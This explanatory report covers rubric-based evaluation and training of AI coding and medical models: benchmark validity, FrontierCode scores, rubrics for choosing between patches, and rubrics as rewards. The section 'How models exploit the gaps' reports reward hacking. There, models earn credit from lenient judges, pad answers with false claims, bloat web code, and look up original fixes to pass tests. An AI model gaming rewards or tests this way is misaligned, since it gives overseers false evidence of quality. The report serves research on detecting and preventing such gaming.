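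Companies with many users can compare scores with what developers do afterwards. *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, by Jain, describes an internal benchmark at Cursor, a code editor company, built from real requests that led to saved code. Jain reports that its rankings match developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic, which catch changes that look right to a grader but work badly for developers. This is probably the closest published check of predictive validity, but Jain does not list the individual outcome measures, and the results shown cover only correctness.

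A rubric score can rank models well without being a good guide to any single piece of work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares rubric judges with human ratings on 671 web-page tasks, with an average of 25.9 criteria each. Depending on the judge, the ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. But the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of that disagreement.

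Comparisons with other benchmarks provide weaker evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores should converge when they measure the same ability and still distinguish different abilities. Cognition's table for SWE-2 gives results for seven models on several benchmarks. The same kind of rank correlation is 0.82 between FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and 0.54 between FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE. Terminal-Bench 4 and DeepSWE both grade with tests, and the correlation between them is 0.61. Seven models are too few for firm conclusions, but these figures don't show that FrontierCode measures a quality that tests miss. A second benchmark of code quality, with different maintainers, would make a better comparison.

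### Why SWE-2 fell behind Grok

On FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%. On version 2.0, Grok scored 28.6% and SWE-2 scored 23.9%. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models Cognition compared, 24 kept the same order on both versions. The other four pairs all include SWE-2 or its base model, Kimi K3.

Chance could explain part of the change. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, their average gap over 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 points. SWE-2's 2.4-point lead on the old version would be less than one standard error, and its 4.7-point deficit on a new version of similar size would be less than two, so neither would clearly exceed what chance could produce.

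The extra blocking criteria would lower everyone's score. Suppose a model meets each of n criteria independently with probability p, so that its pass rate is pⁿ. With 43% more criteria of the same difficulty, the new rate is the old one raised to the power of 1.43. Treating the published scores as pass rates gives these predictions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Predicted from more criteria | Version 2.0 |
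|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 42% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 41% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 37% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 35% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 31% | 17.7% |

By this calculation, the number of criteria accounts for about 13 of the 20 points that the eight models lost on average. It can't explain the new ranking, because raising two scores to the same power never reverses their order. It also can't explain why the two leading models did slightly better than predicted and the others much worse. To explain that, the new tasks or criteria must differ in kind from the old ones.

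Harder tasks are a plausible reason for the wider gap. SWE-2 led GPT-6 Astra 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trailed it 27.3% to 57.9% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. Terminal-Bench has no maintainers' rubric, so changes to rubric criteria can't have caused the drop there. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why Grok overtook SWE-2, which had beaten the earlier Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.

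SWE-2's training probably didn't cause its drop in score under the new emphasis on thoroughness, although it did penalize costly attempts. Cognition used the reward R = S − λC, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. At medium effort, SWE-2 makes its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for its predecessor, and a model that reads less code could more easily overlook a second copy of a bug. But Kimi K3 lost 26.5 points without this extra training, and SWE-2 lost 26.1.

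SWE-2 kept its lead over Kimi K3 on 2.0, which makes tuning to the old version unlikely. However, Kimi K3 had already had a lot of training on coding tasks, some of which may have suited the older version better. Harder tasks and different criteria still seem the most likely explanation for the large drops, while the swap between SWE-2 and Grok could be partly luck. A lead of two or three points on one version is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

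### Rubrics that choose between patches

Developers also use rubrics to improve a model's work. The simplest way is to generate several patches and keep the highest-scoring one. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, using rubrics written by an agent instead of a maintainer.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository as it stood before the fix. It could read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference solution or the version history. It then wrote a rubric with four groups of criteria:

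- **File change:** the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- **Specification:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things widely or make other unwanted changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 read the issue, the rubric and the patch, and marked each criterion pass or fail without running any code. The score was the weighted share of criteria that passed. Two smaller models each wrote 16 patches per task, and the researchers checked with the hidden tests how often each selection method chose a working patch:

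| Method of choosing among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| A judge's estimate, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

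The rubric did best of the practical methods, achieving more than half of the possible gain over random choice. It cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for the agent's tests. It beat a judge without a rubric by 3.5 to 4 points. The standard error of its 54.2% score is about 2.2 points, so the lead is plausible but not very precise.

Exploring the repository made the criteria more specific. Without access to it, Sonnet wrote that a patch should target the code for "relational operators in the parser", but with access it named the method to add and the class to add it to. Rubrics written without access scored 4.0 points lower at selecting Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder. But a criterion that names a method can also reject a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere, as the hidden test for get_annotation did. Human patches that the projects had merged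 averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics and lost points mostly for where they made their changes.

The researchers also looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In one task, the charting library Matplotlib crashed because it passed an empty value where the code needed a drawing object. The patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size in that case, but it didn't supply the missing object. GPT-5 classified 54% of such rubric failures as useful and 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. These figures are only a rough guide because no person made the classifications.

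The experiment measures how well rubrics predict hidden-test results, not maintainers' decisions. False positives also matter more when a rubric is used to select among patches. Suppose only one of 16 patches is sound. If it has a 74% chance of passing the rubric and each of the 15 bad patches has a 5% chance, then on average 0.74 sound patches and 0.75 bad ones pass, so a passing patch is about as likely to be bad as sound.

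### Rubrics as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. For code, the reward often comes from tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics for questions in medicine and science, where a test is often impossible. They point out that a test is a special case of a rubric, with a single pass-or-fail criterion.

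Larger models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 16 answers per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried two ways to calculate the reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall.

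One experiment compared rewards on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
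| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In the main experiments, rubric rewards produced relative score gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over ratings that used neither a rubric nor a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

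The GPQA gain is smaller than the HealthBench gain but more convincing. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning what this judge rewards. GPQA's multiple-choice questions have known answers, so little of the GPQA gain could come from this.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. An agent writes a rubric for each issue, and some criteria cover how the coding agent works, such as whether it keeps repeating unhelpful checks.

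### How models exploit the gaps

Training a model on a score encourages it to find any way of raising that score, including ways the designers didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking caused by a judge misapplying the rubric from reward hacking caused by omissions in the rubric.

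To study the judge, they trained a model very similar to the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, again on medicine and science. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. Three stronger models checked the same answers, and the researchers counted the credits that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
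| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the model's training score kept rising after real progress had stopped. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, that never made the required statement, or that only covered the right general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions.

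A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The judges without a rubric could also be wrong, but their ratings suggest that the model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Such answers scored better because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded something that an answer contained, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

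A code rubric can have the same imbalance. In the logging example, seven of the ten points reward a working function and a new test, and only two depend on leaving other files alone. No criterion would penalize forty lines of needless error handling in the function itself. FrontierCode's limits on patch size address this more directly than another criterion about good style would.

When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, one judge graded the source code and screenshots against a rubric. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The team then used a judge that clicked through each page in a browser and graded what happened. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on test tasks.

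Tests have a similar weakness. On three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of one Qwen model's attempts passed after suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. When a monitor penalized such behaviour during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

Researchers are trying several remedies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can tell when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a model can rely less on any single loophole. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Over several rounds, Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to strengthen the graders in its own training.

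A benchmark can lose validity in this way even if nobody trains on its tasks. Bean and colleagues warn that when developers keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it. Cognition reported 81% fewer grading errors when it launched FrontierCode, before developers could adapt to the benchmark. The error rate may be higher for models trained with similar rubrics, so Cognition would need to measure it again for each new generation of models.
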